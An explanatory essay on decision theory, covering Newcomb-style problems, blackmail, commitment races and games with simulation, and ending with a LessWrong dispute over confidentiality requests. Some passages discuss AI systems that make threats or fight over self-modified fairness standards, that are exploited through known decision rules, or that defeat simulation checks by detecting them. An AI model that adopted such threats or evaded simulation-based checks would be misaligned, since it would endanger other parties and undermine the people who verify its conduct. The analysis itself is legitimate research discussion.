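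Schwarz refereed an earlier version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and based a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*, on his report. He adds there that how well a decision theory does depends on the environment, since someone might reward causal decision theorists and punish functional ones. He also describes a man who knows that having a child would make him miserable, but who believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory had favoured childlessness, the man might never have existed. Because the man values existing, functional decision theory requires him to have the child and be miserable.

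Schwarz's technical objection is that it is unclear how to imagine a function giving an output that it does not give. If the function's answer is "one box", then "the answer is 'both boxes'" is mathematically false, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason from such a falsehood, but they reply that mathematicians manage to reason about unproved claims that may turn out to be impossible.

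MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems are computing the same function. He gives the example of a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. It may be computing the negative of each sum, or people there may use the minus sign to mean "positive". The calculator's physical workings are the same on either interpretation.

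He also points out that a predictor doesn't have to model anyone's reasoning. If Scots tended to take one box and English people tended to take both, a predictor could base its predictions on nationality. A functional decision theorist would presumably treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes. The theory would then support taking one box, as its supporters want, only with some predictors, and a small change in how a predictor works could reverse what you ought to do.

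### Paying after the coin has landed

Updateless reasoning is hardest to accept when the agent can no longer benefit from it. In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, provided she predicts that you would have paid her $100 on tails. If it lands tails, she asks you for the $100. The coin has landed tails, and you must decide whether to pay.

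Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. If the predictor is right with probability q, being someone who pays is still better than being someone who refuses whenever q is above 0.505. After the coin lands tails, paying only costs you $100, so causal and evidential decision theorists refuse. An updateless agent pays because the policy of paying looked best before the toss.

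Ada and Ben faced a similar problem, since whoever won their coin toss would no longer agree to share. But they could have made a contract before the toss, while you may not hear about the predictor's offer until after you have lost.

It is also unclear how much of what it knows an updateless agent should disregard. Suppose the coin turns out to have tails on both sides. Judged from when you thought the coin was fair, a policy of paying was worth $4,950. If you disregard only the result of the toss and keep what you now know about the coin, the same policy was worth −$100. You could also go back to before you knew anything about coins or predictors, but it is hard to say what probabilities you would use then. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, a LessWrong post, mentions a 2023 attempt by Macé, Clifton and Kollin to let updateless agents use some of what they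 have learned, but its author doubts it succeeds.

### Binding oneself beforehand

Causal decision theorists agree that you benefit from being someone who will pay. If you know you will face Newcomb's problem and the predictor has not yet examined you, committing yourself to taking only one box will cause her to fill it. Schwarz writes in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that nobody disputes that you should do this if you can.

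Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne called such a commitment "binding" in 2004. They showed that it would help with several puzzles about infinite sequences of choices, and concluded that an ideally rational agent must be able to bind itself. Christopher Meacham replied in 2010 that one might as well say that an ideally rational agent must be able to choose at random, which he thought clearly false. Schwarz has defended the claim about randomness and has some sympathy with the claim about binding.

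But Schwarz denies that binding makes it rational to choose one box. A bound agent makes no decision at the boxes, because it automatically carries out its earlier plan. The rational decision was to bind itself, and an agent that is still free to choose should take both boxes. The same goes for counterfactual mugging. Someone who signed up before the toss pays the $100 as they would any lost bet, but someone who first hears of the offer after the coin lands tails should keep the money.

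Yudkowsky and Soares find this unsatisfactory because binding yourself takes foresight and may take considerable resources. They argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it must also be rational to behave predictably as though you had. They add that a causal decision theorist who could rewrite their own way of deciding would produce a strange hybrid. If they did so on Tuesday, they would take one box from a predictor who examined them on Wednesday but both boxes from one who examined them on Monday, since Tuesday's change could not have affected Monday's prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares think a correct theory should endorse its own use. Some causal decision theorists accept the inconsistency and don't consider it irrational.

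Schwarz reports that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn thinks you should commit now to taking one box, in case you ever meet such a predictor, but Schwarz argues that it depends on which predictor you expect to meet. In Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she thinks you would take *both* boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes from this demon, but people committed to one box in the original problem leave with $1,000 and the others with $1,001,000. If both predictors are 99 per cent accurate, a commitment to one box gains $979,000 on average in Newcomb's problem and loses $980,000 in the revenge version, so it pays only if you are more likely to face the original.

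One reader answered that people reward trustworthiness all the time, while demons who punish it are rare. That seems right about ordinary life, and the two charities would certainly benefit more from a reputation for honouring plans than from one for exploiting them. Schwarz replied that ordinary people also care about integrity, reputation and one another, so comparing only the money may exaggerate how often they face Newcomb's problem.

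Schwarz would rather design an agent that cares about the right things than one that follows a different decision theory. The scrupulous receivers described earlier are agents of this kind, since they honour the plan for ordinary causal reasons. A hitchhiker who would feel more than $1,000 worth of shame at cheating the driver will pay, and the driver can see that. The method fails for someone who cares only about money, and Schwarz accepts that his agent would still take both transparent boxes.

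### The bomb

MacAskill devised a case to show what functional decision theory implies. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right, and she left a note saying she had predicted Right. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. You are the last person in the universe, your life is happy, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

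Causal and evidential decision theorists pay the $100, while a functional decision theorist takes Left. MacAskill objects to taking Left because of a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one. Taking Left violates this principle because it means burning to death, which is clearly worse than paying $100.

His description doesn't make clear whether the predictor considered what you would do if you saw a bomb or if you saw an empty box. The post on commitment theory rewrites the case so that she predicted what you would do if you saw the bomb, which makes it much like the transparent-box problem.

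Defenders of functional decision theory judge the choice from a point before the prediction is made. Someone who would take Right on seeing a bomb in Left will almost certainly find one there and pay $100. Someone who would take Left even then will almost certainly find it empty and pay nothing, with one chance in a trillion trillion of burning to death. People accept far greater risks when they drive across town to save money. If you would pay at most $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, you should prefer the policy of taking Left whenever the predictor's error rate is below 1 in 100,000.

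This is a good argument for wanting to be someone who would take Left, at least if such a predictor might one day examine you. It is much weaker as advice to someone looking at the bomb, because the unlikely error has already happened and taking Left will not save them anything. In MacAskill's original version, they might be the predictor's simulation, and taking Left would then keep the bomb away from the real person. But that reason does not apply if they care only about themselves, or if the predictor did not use a simulation. Anyone who really saw the bomb would also have good reason to doubt the note, the predictor's record or their own sanity.

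Gauthier later revised his view to say that you should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. The hitchhiker should pay, because being alive and $1,000 poorer is better than dying in the desert. Someone facing two full boxes should leave the $1,000, because if they hadn't planned to leave it, they would probably have found the second box empty. But a person who has lost the coin toss should keep the $100, and a person who sees the bomb should take Right. However, a predictor who knows that you follow this rule will never give you $10,000 on heads.

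### Theories of commitment

Much of this disagreement may come from people asking different questions. MacAskill notes that one can judge acts, dispositions or decision procedures, and that the best disposition may not always produce the best act. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* takes decision theory to be about which decisions are sensible. It treats which dispositions to have and how to design an agent as separate questions. A reply on LessWrong objects that this wins the argument by definition.

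The post on commitment theory proposes leaving the word "rational" to causal and evidential decision theorists and treating functional and updateless decision theories as accounts of which commitments to make. Everyone agrees that you should bind yourself to pay the driver if you can do so before she meets you. The post recommends making one "great commitment" now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, and working out the details later. A person who has made this commitment pays the driver, refuses to pay blackmailers and takes Left, just as a functional decision theorist would. But they can admit that taking Left is irrational and say that they are keeping a commitment their past self made.

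On this reading, nobody has to claim that a choice can affect the past or that a visible bomb may not be there. Philosophers can then argue about how much the commitment should cover, and psychologists about whether people can keep it. The post compares keeping it to getting up early because you decided to the night before, which sometimes works even when you don't feel like it in the morning. Keeping a commitment to walk into a fire would be much harder.

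The post overstates its case when it calls the great commitment tautologically beneficial. Newcomb's Revenge shows that even a commitment to take one box is beneficial only if you expect to meet the right predictors. A commitment also cannot influence a prediction made before it. The post's author thinks this hardly matters for people, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough before they commit. Such a predictor would have to distinguish people who would later make the great commitment from people who would later adopt functional decision theory, and the two are very similar. The timing would still matter to a hitchhiker who first thought of making the commitment after the driver had assessed them.

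The author does not prefer this account either, and believes that any full justification for taking Left must address what is real and what a choice can control. Wei Dai objected in the comments that accepting this account is premature. Until philosophers have ruled out a better account of rationality, one that would let people always act rationally, he saw no reason to accept that people should force their future selves to be irrational.

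## How can a known decision rule be exploited, and what protects it?

The predictor in Newcomb's problem uses her knowledge of how people reason to decide whom to make rich. Someone with the same knowledge could use it to take those people's money. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who does this.

### The adversarial offer

The seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and both believe her prediction is 75 per cent likely to be right.

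Whichever box he buys therefore has a 25 per cent chance of holding $3. He pays $1 for something worth 75 cents, so he loses 25 cents on average. An evidential decision theorist sees this and buys nothing.

A causal decision theorist ignores the evidence his choice gives about the seller's prediction, because he can't change what she did yesterday. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy the first box, the second box or neither. The first box is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is ½ or more. That box looks worth at least $1.50 to him, so he buys it.

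As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty. She could then buy it back for 80 cents, leaving him with a certain loss of 20 cents. The post *Dutch-Booking CDT* generalizes this method. Whenever an agent's causal and evidential expectations differ, a bookmaker can offer one bet along with the decision and another immediately afterwards. But a buyer who knows the second offer is coming may foresee that he will accept it, and so refuse the first.

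Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this difficulty by putting the extra offer first. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to sell the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer must forecast his own behaviour on Tuesday, as he would forecast anyone else's. He expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents, so he pays the 20 cents, although he could have kept all his money by declining both offers.

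Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay* describes a similar mistake with more money at stake. Someone has already used a brain scan to put $1 million in whichever of two boxes you will not end up taking. You can take a box now, or accept $1,000 to wait five minutes and then choose. A causal decision theorist thinks either box might hold the million if they choose now, but expects to pick the empty one if they wait, so they turn down the $1,000.

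### Can the buyer protect himself?

The seller can exploit a causal decision theorist even if her predictions are only slightly better than chance. Suppose she is right 55 per cent of the time and puts $2.10 in the box she expects him to leave. He thinks at least one box is worth $1.05 or more, but the box he buys has a 45 per cent chance of being full, so it is worth about 95 cents on average. People are often this predictable. By October 2020, one online program had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors and won 61 per cent more often than it lost. If the buyer is a computer program that makes no random choices, a seller who has its code can predict it perfectly.

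Neal wonders whether the adversarial offer might be impossible to set up, for a reason he gives when discussing a related problem, but he leaves the question open.

The buyer could protect himself by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict. She has filled at least one box, so the coin would pick a full one at least half the time, and he would gain at least 50 cents on average. But under causal decision theory, the coin never looks better than the more promising box, so he need not toss it. The seller can also watch him and empty both boxes if he takes out a coin. Tossing it then looks worse than buying nothing, so he chooses a box himself and becomes predictable again.

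*Dicing with death*, a post on Schwarz's blog, argues that almost every supposed counterexample to causal decision theory neglects how people's beliefs change as they deliberate. As the buyer leans towards the first box, he becomes more confident that it is empty, which pushes him back towards the second. The seller can still exploit him, though, because if he ends up evenly balanced between the two, each box still looks worth $1.50 and he buys one.

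Some causal decision theorists accept only ratifiable choices, which still look best to someone who knows they will make them. None of the buyer's three options is ratifiable. If he knows he will buy one box, he would rather have the other, and if he knows he will buy neither, he thinks both are probably full, so he would rather buy one. Choosing a policy in advance is more useful on Monday, because declining both offers is better than paying 20 cents. But it doesn't help a buyer whose only decision comes after the prediction.

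In the most promising repair that Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss, the buyer considers two sets of probabilities. The first box is probably empty under one set, and the second is probably empty under the other. He judges each purchase by whichever set makes it look worse, so both boxes look like bad deals and he buys neither. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so gains him an extra $1,000 under any probabilities. But if he were this cautious with everyone, he would turn down many good offers, so he needs some way to tell when he is betting against a predictor.

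The adversarial offer is harder to dismiss than Newcomb's problem, which people sometimes reject because nobody is likely to hand out millions of dollars to strangers. The seller in the adversarial offer makes a profit, and so has a reason to look for customers. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), a paper on exploitable weaknesses in advanced AI systems, describes a similar game that a causal agent would play repeatedly, losing every round.

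### A letter about termites

The evidential decision theorist has a different weakness, which Levinstein and Soares illustrate with a case they call XOR blackmail. ("XOR" is the logician's term for "one or the other but not both".)

A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is greedy but known to be honest finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay if he sent her a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if the house has termites or she will pay, but not both. The letter explains this rule.

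Once it arrives, an evidential decision theorist reasons that if she pays, she almost certainly has no termites, and if she refuses, she almost certainly does. Paying is much better news, so she pays. But the money does nothing to the termites, as this table shows for a predictor who is never wrong:

| | House has termites | House has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
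| She would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

If the chance of termites is 1 per cent, someone who would pay expects to lose 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990, and someone who would refuse expects to lose $10,000. The predictor makes $990 on average from each person who would pay. He makes nothing from those who would refuse, and he gives those of them who have termites a free and accurate warning.

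A causal decision theorist refuses to pay because paying can't remove termites. A functional decision theorist refuses because her answer affects only the circumstances in which the letter comes. If she considered the question before any letter arrived, even an evidential decision theorist would prefer to be someone who refuses, much as she would want to bind herself to a choice before seeing two transparent boxes.

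In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the name "blackmail" because the predictor did not put the termites there and isn't threatening to do anything. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) contains an earlier version of the dilemma, in which the victim is an AI that has grown rich on the stock market and the letter-writer is a researcher with access to its source code. The paper also reports that attempts to fix evidential decision theory by letting agents reconsider partway through a decision have largely failed. MIRI, the research institute that Soares directed, says in its summary *New paper* (2017) that the changes that allow an evidential decision theorist to smoke in the smoking lesion problem do not help with the termites either.

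Someone who knows which of the two standard theories a person follows can therefore exploit a causal decision theorist by selling boxes, or an evidential decision theorist by sending letters. A functional decision theorist neither buys the boxes nor pays the letter writer, but functional decision theory has its own awkward cases, such as the bomb.

### Threats and refusals

Ordinary blackmailers threaten to cause the harm themselves. Suppose a man has letters that would cost him and his former business partner 100 each if he published them, and he demands 10 from her to keep quiet. If he could still decide after she refused, he would keep quiet to avoid his own loss. So he has to commit in advance to publishing unless she pays.

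If she takes his commitment as settled, she pays 10 to avoid losing 100. He never has to publish, so it doesn't matter how much publishing would hurt him. But if she has already committed to refusing and he takes that as settled, he would lose 100 by making a threat and gain nothing, so he says nothing and neither of them loses anything.

Committing earlier matters less than having the other party treat one's policy as fixed. Each party would like to choose a policy and let the other adapt to it, but they can't both do so. If both try, they get stuck in the same endless loop as two programs that simulate each other.

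Once the man has committed himself, his partner can no longer deter him by resolving not to pay. She may not need to, though. If she is an updateless agent, she was already disposed to refuse before he thought of threatening her, and a blackmailer who understands how she decides will leave her alone. This protects her only from blackmailers who learn how she decides before they commit themselves.

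A blackmailer usually has to guess whether his victim will pay. If he gains 10 when she pays and loses 100 when he publishes, and he always publishes when she doesn't pay, he gains on average only if 10r > 100(1 − r), where r is the probability that she pays. So r must be above about 91 per cent. If he would lose only 1 by publishing, r must be above only about 9 per cent. If he would enjoy publishing, a policy of refusal won't deter him.

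Refusing also hurts the victim when it fails to deter a threat. With these numbers, she loses 100 each time she refuses a threat and 10 each time she pays, so refusing is the better policy only if it prevents more than nine threats in ten.

### The race to commit

When both sides understand the advantage of committing first, each has a reason to hurry. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, even when someone's past malice created their present options. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect.

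His simplest example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, since the other has to swerve. But both may throw out their wheels before either sees what the other has done. Suppose a win scores 10, a loss scores −10, a crash scores −100 for each driver, and both score 0 if both swerve. Suppose also that a driver who keeps the wheel always swerves. If each throws out the wheel one time in ten, neither can do better by changing that frequency alone. They crash in one game in a hundred and average −1 each, but would average 0 if both always kept their wheels.

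Agents can also end up in conflict while trying to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that modify themselves to punish bullying but have different standards of fairness. System A uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which makes the two sides' gains proportional to the most that each could have hoped for. System B uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains. Suppose they are dividing 10 units and B can't use more than 6. A's standard gives 6.25 to A and 3.75 to B, while B's standard gives 5 to each. If A is committed to getting 6.25 and B to getting 5, each regards the other as a bully, and they fight.

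Kokotajlo argues that even systems clever enough to modify themselves may not avoid this problem. They would all benefit from learning more before committing, but each can influence the others more by committing early, when it knows less. Costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but he points out that people find it hard to make drastic commitments stick, whereas an AI system might only have to change its code. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that he couldn't really commit himself to anything at the time. His experience is a reason for caution about the "great commitment" discussed earlier, which a person makes before working it out.

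Kokotajlo says he isn't certain that the problem is big. His argument shows how such a race could happen, but not how often real agents would be in one.

### Ways to slow the race

One possible defence is to avoid learning about the other side before committing, so that its threats can't influence the decision. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post from April 2025 about artificial superintelligence, originally relied on this. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster. Deliberate ignorance is dangerous in Chicken, since two drivers who refuse to look at each other are the most likely to crash.

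An agent can also limit the damage by refusing unfair demands only some of the time. In the 10-unit example, suppose the first system demands 6.25 and the second thinks it deserves 5. The second can accept 80 per cent of the time and fight otherwise. The first then gets 0.8 × 6.25 = 5 on average, so it gains nothing by asking for more than 5. If the first system believes its demand is fair and won't reduce it, they fight one time in five instead of every time.

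A third possibility is to make commitments that can be revised on grounds stated in advance. For example, the second system could agree to meet the first halfway if the first proves that it adopted its standard before it knew anything about the second. The first would get 5.625 and the second 4.375, which both prefer to a fight. Threats must not count as grounds for revision, or the commitment would not protect against them.

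Under this rule, an agent that expects others to meet it halfway gains half a unit for each extra unit its standard claims, so it has a reason to adopt a greedy standard before it interacts with them. The second system could reduce this incentive by listing the few standards it will recognise. The two systems would then have to agree on the list, which is probably easier than agreeing on one standard but could lead them to compete over the list instead.

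### Paying to simulate the other player

The predictors discussed so far gave up nothing to learn what others would do. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to run a copy of another and see what it will do.

In the paper's main example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to a company's AI system. If the system cooperates, she and the company gain $25,000 each. If it defects, she loses the $100,000 and the company gains $150,000. Without simulation, she keeps her money. If she can simulate the system for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which the company makes it defect 7 per cent of the time, and Alice simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without simulating. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

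The first charity could use the same method if the second let a program decide what to do with the plan. Suppose running a simulation lowers the first charity's payoff by 0.2. In equilibrium, the first charity simulates the program 40 per cent of the time and otherwise shares the plan without checking. The second submits an exploiting program 5 per cent of the time. The first charity's expected payoff is then 2.65 and the second's is 3, up from 0 for both. If simulating lowers the payoff by less, the second charity submits an exploiting program less often, but the first does not simulate more often.

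Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation that takes little effort makes an outcome like this possible whenever the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player who can be simulated. The proof assumes a technical condition about ties. The equilibrium without trust can still exist, so the players reach the better one only if they expect it.

Simulation can harm both players when one of them has something to hide. Suppose two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. One will keep her share in an account with a four-letter password. The other is unlikely to guess which of the 456,976 possible passwords she will use, and would go to jail if he guessed wrong. If he could easily simulate her, he would learn the password and take her money. She foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither of them earns the 100.

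The ability to simulate the other player may hurt the simulator. In another example, one of the other player's moves is always better for her, so she would normally choose it, giving the simulator 2 and herself 1. If he can simulate her, she can commit to her other move, relying on him to see it and adapt. She then gets 2 and he gets 1.

### When the simulated player can toss a coin

These results assume that a simulation also reveals the outcome of any random choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that a simulation reveals only the odds of each outcome.

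This protects the password, since the second partner can generate it at random and a simulation would not reveal it. But it ruins the arrangement between the charities. Once the first charity has paid for a simulation, it will share its plan with any program that honours plans at least 4/7 of the time. The second therefore submits one that honours them exactly 4/7 of the time. Sharing is then worth nothing on average to the first charity. It can't recover the cost of the simulation, so it neither simulates nor shares. The 2024 paper proves that this kind of simulation never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players if the simulated player sees the other's move before acting, as the second charity does.

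Simulation can still help if the simulator has a safer way to cooperate. In the paper's example, Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000, which earns her and Bob $20,000 each if the robot cooperates and costs her the full $100,000 if it defects. She can also trust it partly, which earns them $10,000 each if it cooperates and costs her $25,000 if it defects. The robot can't detect which she has chosen. If it cooperated less than about 88 per cent of the time, Alice would prefer partial trust, and Bob would earn less. He therefore has a reason to keep it at about 88 per cent, where full trust earns Alice nearly $5,900 on average, enough to pay for a $2,000 simulation. The first charity might do something similar by sharing part of its plan, if the second charity's program could not detect that anything was missing.

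As with the commitment devices described earlier, none of this works if the owner can run a different program afterwards or if the program can detect that it is being simulated.

### What to show and what to hide

A policy of refusing threats has to be public, because a blackmailer who doesn't know about it will make the threat anyway. A policy of honouring plans also has to be public, because it helps the second charity only if the first knows about it. Passwords and the location of the woodland have to stay secret, even when an agent lets others read the rest of its code.

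When a decision rule uses randomness, part of it must be disclosed and part kept secret. The system that fights over one unfair demand in five must let the other side know those odds, or the other side has no reason to ask for less. It must also keep the outcome of each draw secret, because an opponent who could foresee it would make an unfair demand only when the system was going to accept. The buyer of the boxes must also hide the fact that he is tossing a coin, since the seller can punish him for that alone.

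Keeping the decision rule secret is a less reliable protection. Secrecy might protect a causal decision theorist from the seller, but people who would refuse blackmail want others to know that. If they could prove it, blackmailers would infer that anyone who offered no proof was likely to pay, just as buyers infer that sellers who show no evidence have poor goods. An AI system may be able to prove this by showing its code. Most people can only point to threats they have already refused, and someone who has never been threatened has no such record.

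## Is a receiver bound by a condition requested after disclosure?

People don't always settle terms before they speak. Suppose the first charity's director tells the second charity that she will launch a public appeal for donations in May. She later realises that the second charity could exploit the date, and asks it not to act on the information. The second charity has promised nothing, and she can no longer withhold the date to get a promise.

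In November 2025, Mikhail Samin and Oliver Habryka argued about a request of this kind on LessWrong, the forum Habryka runs. Samin had told Habryka about some plans, hoping that this would lead to cooperation, and afterwards asked him not to act on the information for any other purpose. Habryka declined. Samin made his case in a post, *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure* (2025), later retitled *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, and Habryka answered in the comments. They disagree about how much Samin asked for and what Habryka said in reply, but we can assess the general rule each defended without settling those facts.

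Samin thinks people with a common aim should be able to tell each other things that could be used against them, and that the listener should not use them that way. Even an opponent should have no reason to regret dealing with such people. The receiver may want something in return, and Samin said he would have been content to hear that remembering the restriction was a small burden and that he now owed a favour.

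*The right answer to "Can you keep a secret?"* describes a similar rule. Its author tries to make sure that people who volunteer private information are no worse off for it, since otherwise they would not volunteer it. The author allows exceptions for corner cases but doesn't list them.

Habryka asks himself whether he would have accepted the information if the condition had come with it. If so, he agrees to the condition afterwards. If not, the discloser can offer to compensate him for keeping the secret. Without an offer, he uses his judgement, and tries to respect the discloser's wishes where that is easy or makes a weaker promise, such as to tell only his team or his partner. He won't agree for nothing to a condition he would have refused beforehand, because he does not want to be easy to exploit.

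The two rules agree about the shared-plan example. The second charity gets 3 by honouring the plan and 0 if it never hears the plan, so it would have accepted a non-use condition in advance. Under Habryka's rule, it should therefore accept one afterwards, even though it could now get 5 by exploiting the plan. The rules differ when honouring the condition leaves the receiver worse off than if it had heard nothing.

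### What should a payment make good?

The news about the appeal is a case of this kind. The second charity had not yet chosen a date for its own appeal. If it now picks April, it will reach their shared donors before the first charity does, so the second gains 1 and the first loses 6. If it tries to honour the request, it can't be sure of picking a date uninfluenced by what it heard, so it has to postpone its appeal until the following year, which leaves it at −3.

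| What happens | First charity | Second charity |
|---|---|---|
| The second never hears the date | 0 | 0 |
| It uses the date freely | −6 | 1 |
| It honours the request for nothing | 0 | −3 |
| It honours the request for a payment of 3 | −3 | 0 |
| It honours the request for a payment of 4 | −4 | 1 |

The two charities together lose 3 if the second honours the request and 5 if it uses the date. A payment can only move the loss of 3 from one charity to the other. If the first charity pays 3, the second is as well off as if it had never heard the date. If the first pays 4, the second is as well off as if it had used the date freely. The first would pay up to 6 to prevent that use.

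The case for 3 is that nobody should profit from somebody else's slip. The case for 4 is that the receiver did nothing wrong in hearing the date and may use it freely, so the discloser is asking it to give up something it already has. Habryka's remarks fit both. He spoke of payment for the cost of keeping the secret, which is 4 if the cost is measured against free use of the information. But he also said he would rather not have received the information at all, which suggests 3.

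Another commenter, David Joshua Sartor, proposed a milder form of Samin's rule, under which the receiver should not leave the discloser worse off for having helped. Samin said this was what he had meant. Habryka thought it a good standard to aim for, but objected that it assumes the disclosure helped the receiver. If the disclosure harmed the receiver, he saw no reason for the receiver to make the discloser whole when the receiver itself is "already not whole".

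Dividing things equally doesn't settle the matter either, because the charities must first agree on a baseline. Samin compared the conduct he had expected with that of a priest of Abadar, a god of exchange in the fiction that inspired his rule. According to Glowfic Wiki's *Abadar*, mortals understand the god's idea of fairness as an even division of the gains from trade, as far as both sides can estimate them. If the baseline is free use, honouring the request saves 2, which the charities can share equally through a payment of 5. If the baseline is never having told, there is only a loss of 3 to divide, and a payment of 1.5 shares it equally.

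A weaker promise may be better than any of these payments. Suppose the second charity runs its appeal in April but agrees not to approach the first charity's largest donors. This might leave the second with 0.5 and cost the first only 2. Both would then do better than if the second complied fully for a payment of 3.

How burdensome a promise is therefore depends on what it rules out. Samin said that he didn't expect anyone to keep separate pictures of the world in their head, and asked only that the receiver not try to use the information to do harm. This is much easier than ignoring the information altogether, but Habryka still found it hard to distinguish using information from merely having it. He wondered whether such a promise would let him write the information in his private notes, raise it in a memo about his organisation's plans, or try to memorise it.

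A receiver that wants payment also has to say so. When a commenter asked Samin whether he had offered any, he said he had not, because he thought Habryka objected to keeping secrets on principle, but that he would have been happy to pay a reasonable price. Habryka said he could have kept the information private if Samin had recognised the burden and owed him "a really small favor", though he doubted that this would have worked. Samin replied that it would have. The favor would have covered only privacy, so they might still have disagreed about whether Habryka could use the information. But they seem to have missed at least a partial agreement because neither proposed payment at the time.

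### Conditions that nobody stated

Sometimes a late request only states what both sides already understood. Ben Pace, another commenter, pointed out that allies expect each other to use sensitive information neutrally or in each other's favour, though they sign no agreement. People can misjudge who their allies are, and so confide in the wrong person or withhold information from an ally.

If both charities thought of themselves as allies, the second was already bound at lunch, before the message arrived. The case is harder if only the first thought so. Pace regarded this as the speaker's mistake. Samin argued that people working on a project whose norms differ from their own should say so before others confide in them.

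Either side could easily have prevented the misunderstanding, but the speaker is usually better placed to do so. Only she knows that she is about to share something sensitive, and she needs to ask only one question. The second charity can't warn her about a particular secret before it knows the secret exists. It can announce a general policy, but that protects only the people who hear it. The responsibility shifts to the second charity if it invited confidences or let the first go on believing that they were allies. *Can you keep this confidential?* recommends that people who will often share secrets discuss their expectations beforehand.

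A late request may also arrive after the receiver has passed the information on, as Simon Lermen noted in a comment on Samin's post. He questioned why anyone should accept secrecy after disclosure, given the burdens of keeping a secret.

### Careless and strategic disclosure

If receivers always honoured late requests without compensation, disclosers would have little reason to think before speaking. Suppose one conversation in 20 contains a slip like the director's, and she could prevent it by pausing in each conversation to ask for terms first, an effort equivalent to losing 0.1. The second charity loses an average of 0.15 per conversation from the slips, but she loses nothing, so she doesn't pause. If she has to pay 3 for each slip, she expects to lose 0.15 per conversation by not pausing, which is more than 0.1, so she pauses.

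If the second charity can freely use what she lets slip, she is too careful. She then expects to lose 0.3 per conversation, so she would pause even if pausing took an effort worth 0.2. That effort is greater than the 0.15 the two charities together would lose from her slips if the second honoured her requests.

A discloser may also reveal information on purpose, to restrict its rivals. If late requests were binding and free, the first charity could mention its appeal to five rivals, send each a late request, and keep all five from raising money that year. Having to pay each rival 3 would make this cost 15. A receiver could abuse a rule that let it charge more. If it could charge 5 for its silence, it would gain 2 from every slip and have a reason to coax people into making them. At a price of 3, it would break even and have no reason to encourage slips.

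These incentives make 3 the best default price for a late condition, but that price is hard to apply. Only the second charity knows what postponing its appeal would cost, and it can exaggerate. If it claims a cost of 5, the first charity will still pay, because paying 5 is better than losing 6.

*The right answer to "Can you keep a secret?"* describes a different way to discourage carelessness. Someone who hands over a secret comes to no harm from it, but the author becomes more guarded with them afterwards. This gives the speaker a reason to be careful without requiring the receiver to use the secret or estimate a price. However, it doesn't compensate receivers for what they lose by staying silent.

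### Who will still speak?

The speaker can't prevent every slip, because she may not realise until later that a remark was sensitive. Joern Stoehler wrote under Samin's post that the dispute had made him slightly more wary of talking in front of Habryka, since he might blurt out something harmful and have no easy way to repair the mistake. Habryka answered that people should learn how burdensome it is to receive information with conditions attached, and should expect others to refuse it often.

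Both effects matter to a receiver that is choosing a policy. Suppose that each conversation is worth 0.25 to the first charity and 0.5 to the second, apart from any slip, and that one in 20 contains a slip that the first cannot foresee. If the first knows the second's policy, it can work out what talking is worth:

| The second charity's policy | Value of talking to the first | Value of talking to the second |
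|---|---|---|
| Use every slip freely | −0.05 | 0.55 |
| Honour late requests for 4 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Honour late requests for 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Honour late requests for nothing | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Under the first policy, the first charity stays away and the second gets nothing. The second would do better even by honouring every late request for free. It does best by charging 4, as long as the first still finds it worthwhile to talk. If talking were worth only 0.18 to the first, it would talk at a price of 3 but not at 4.

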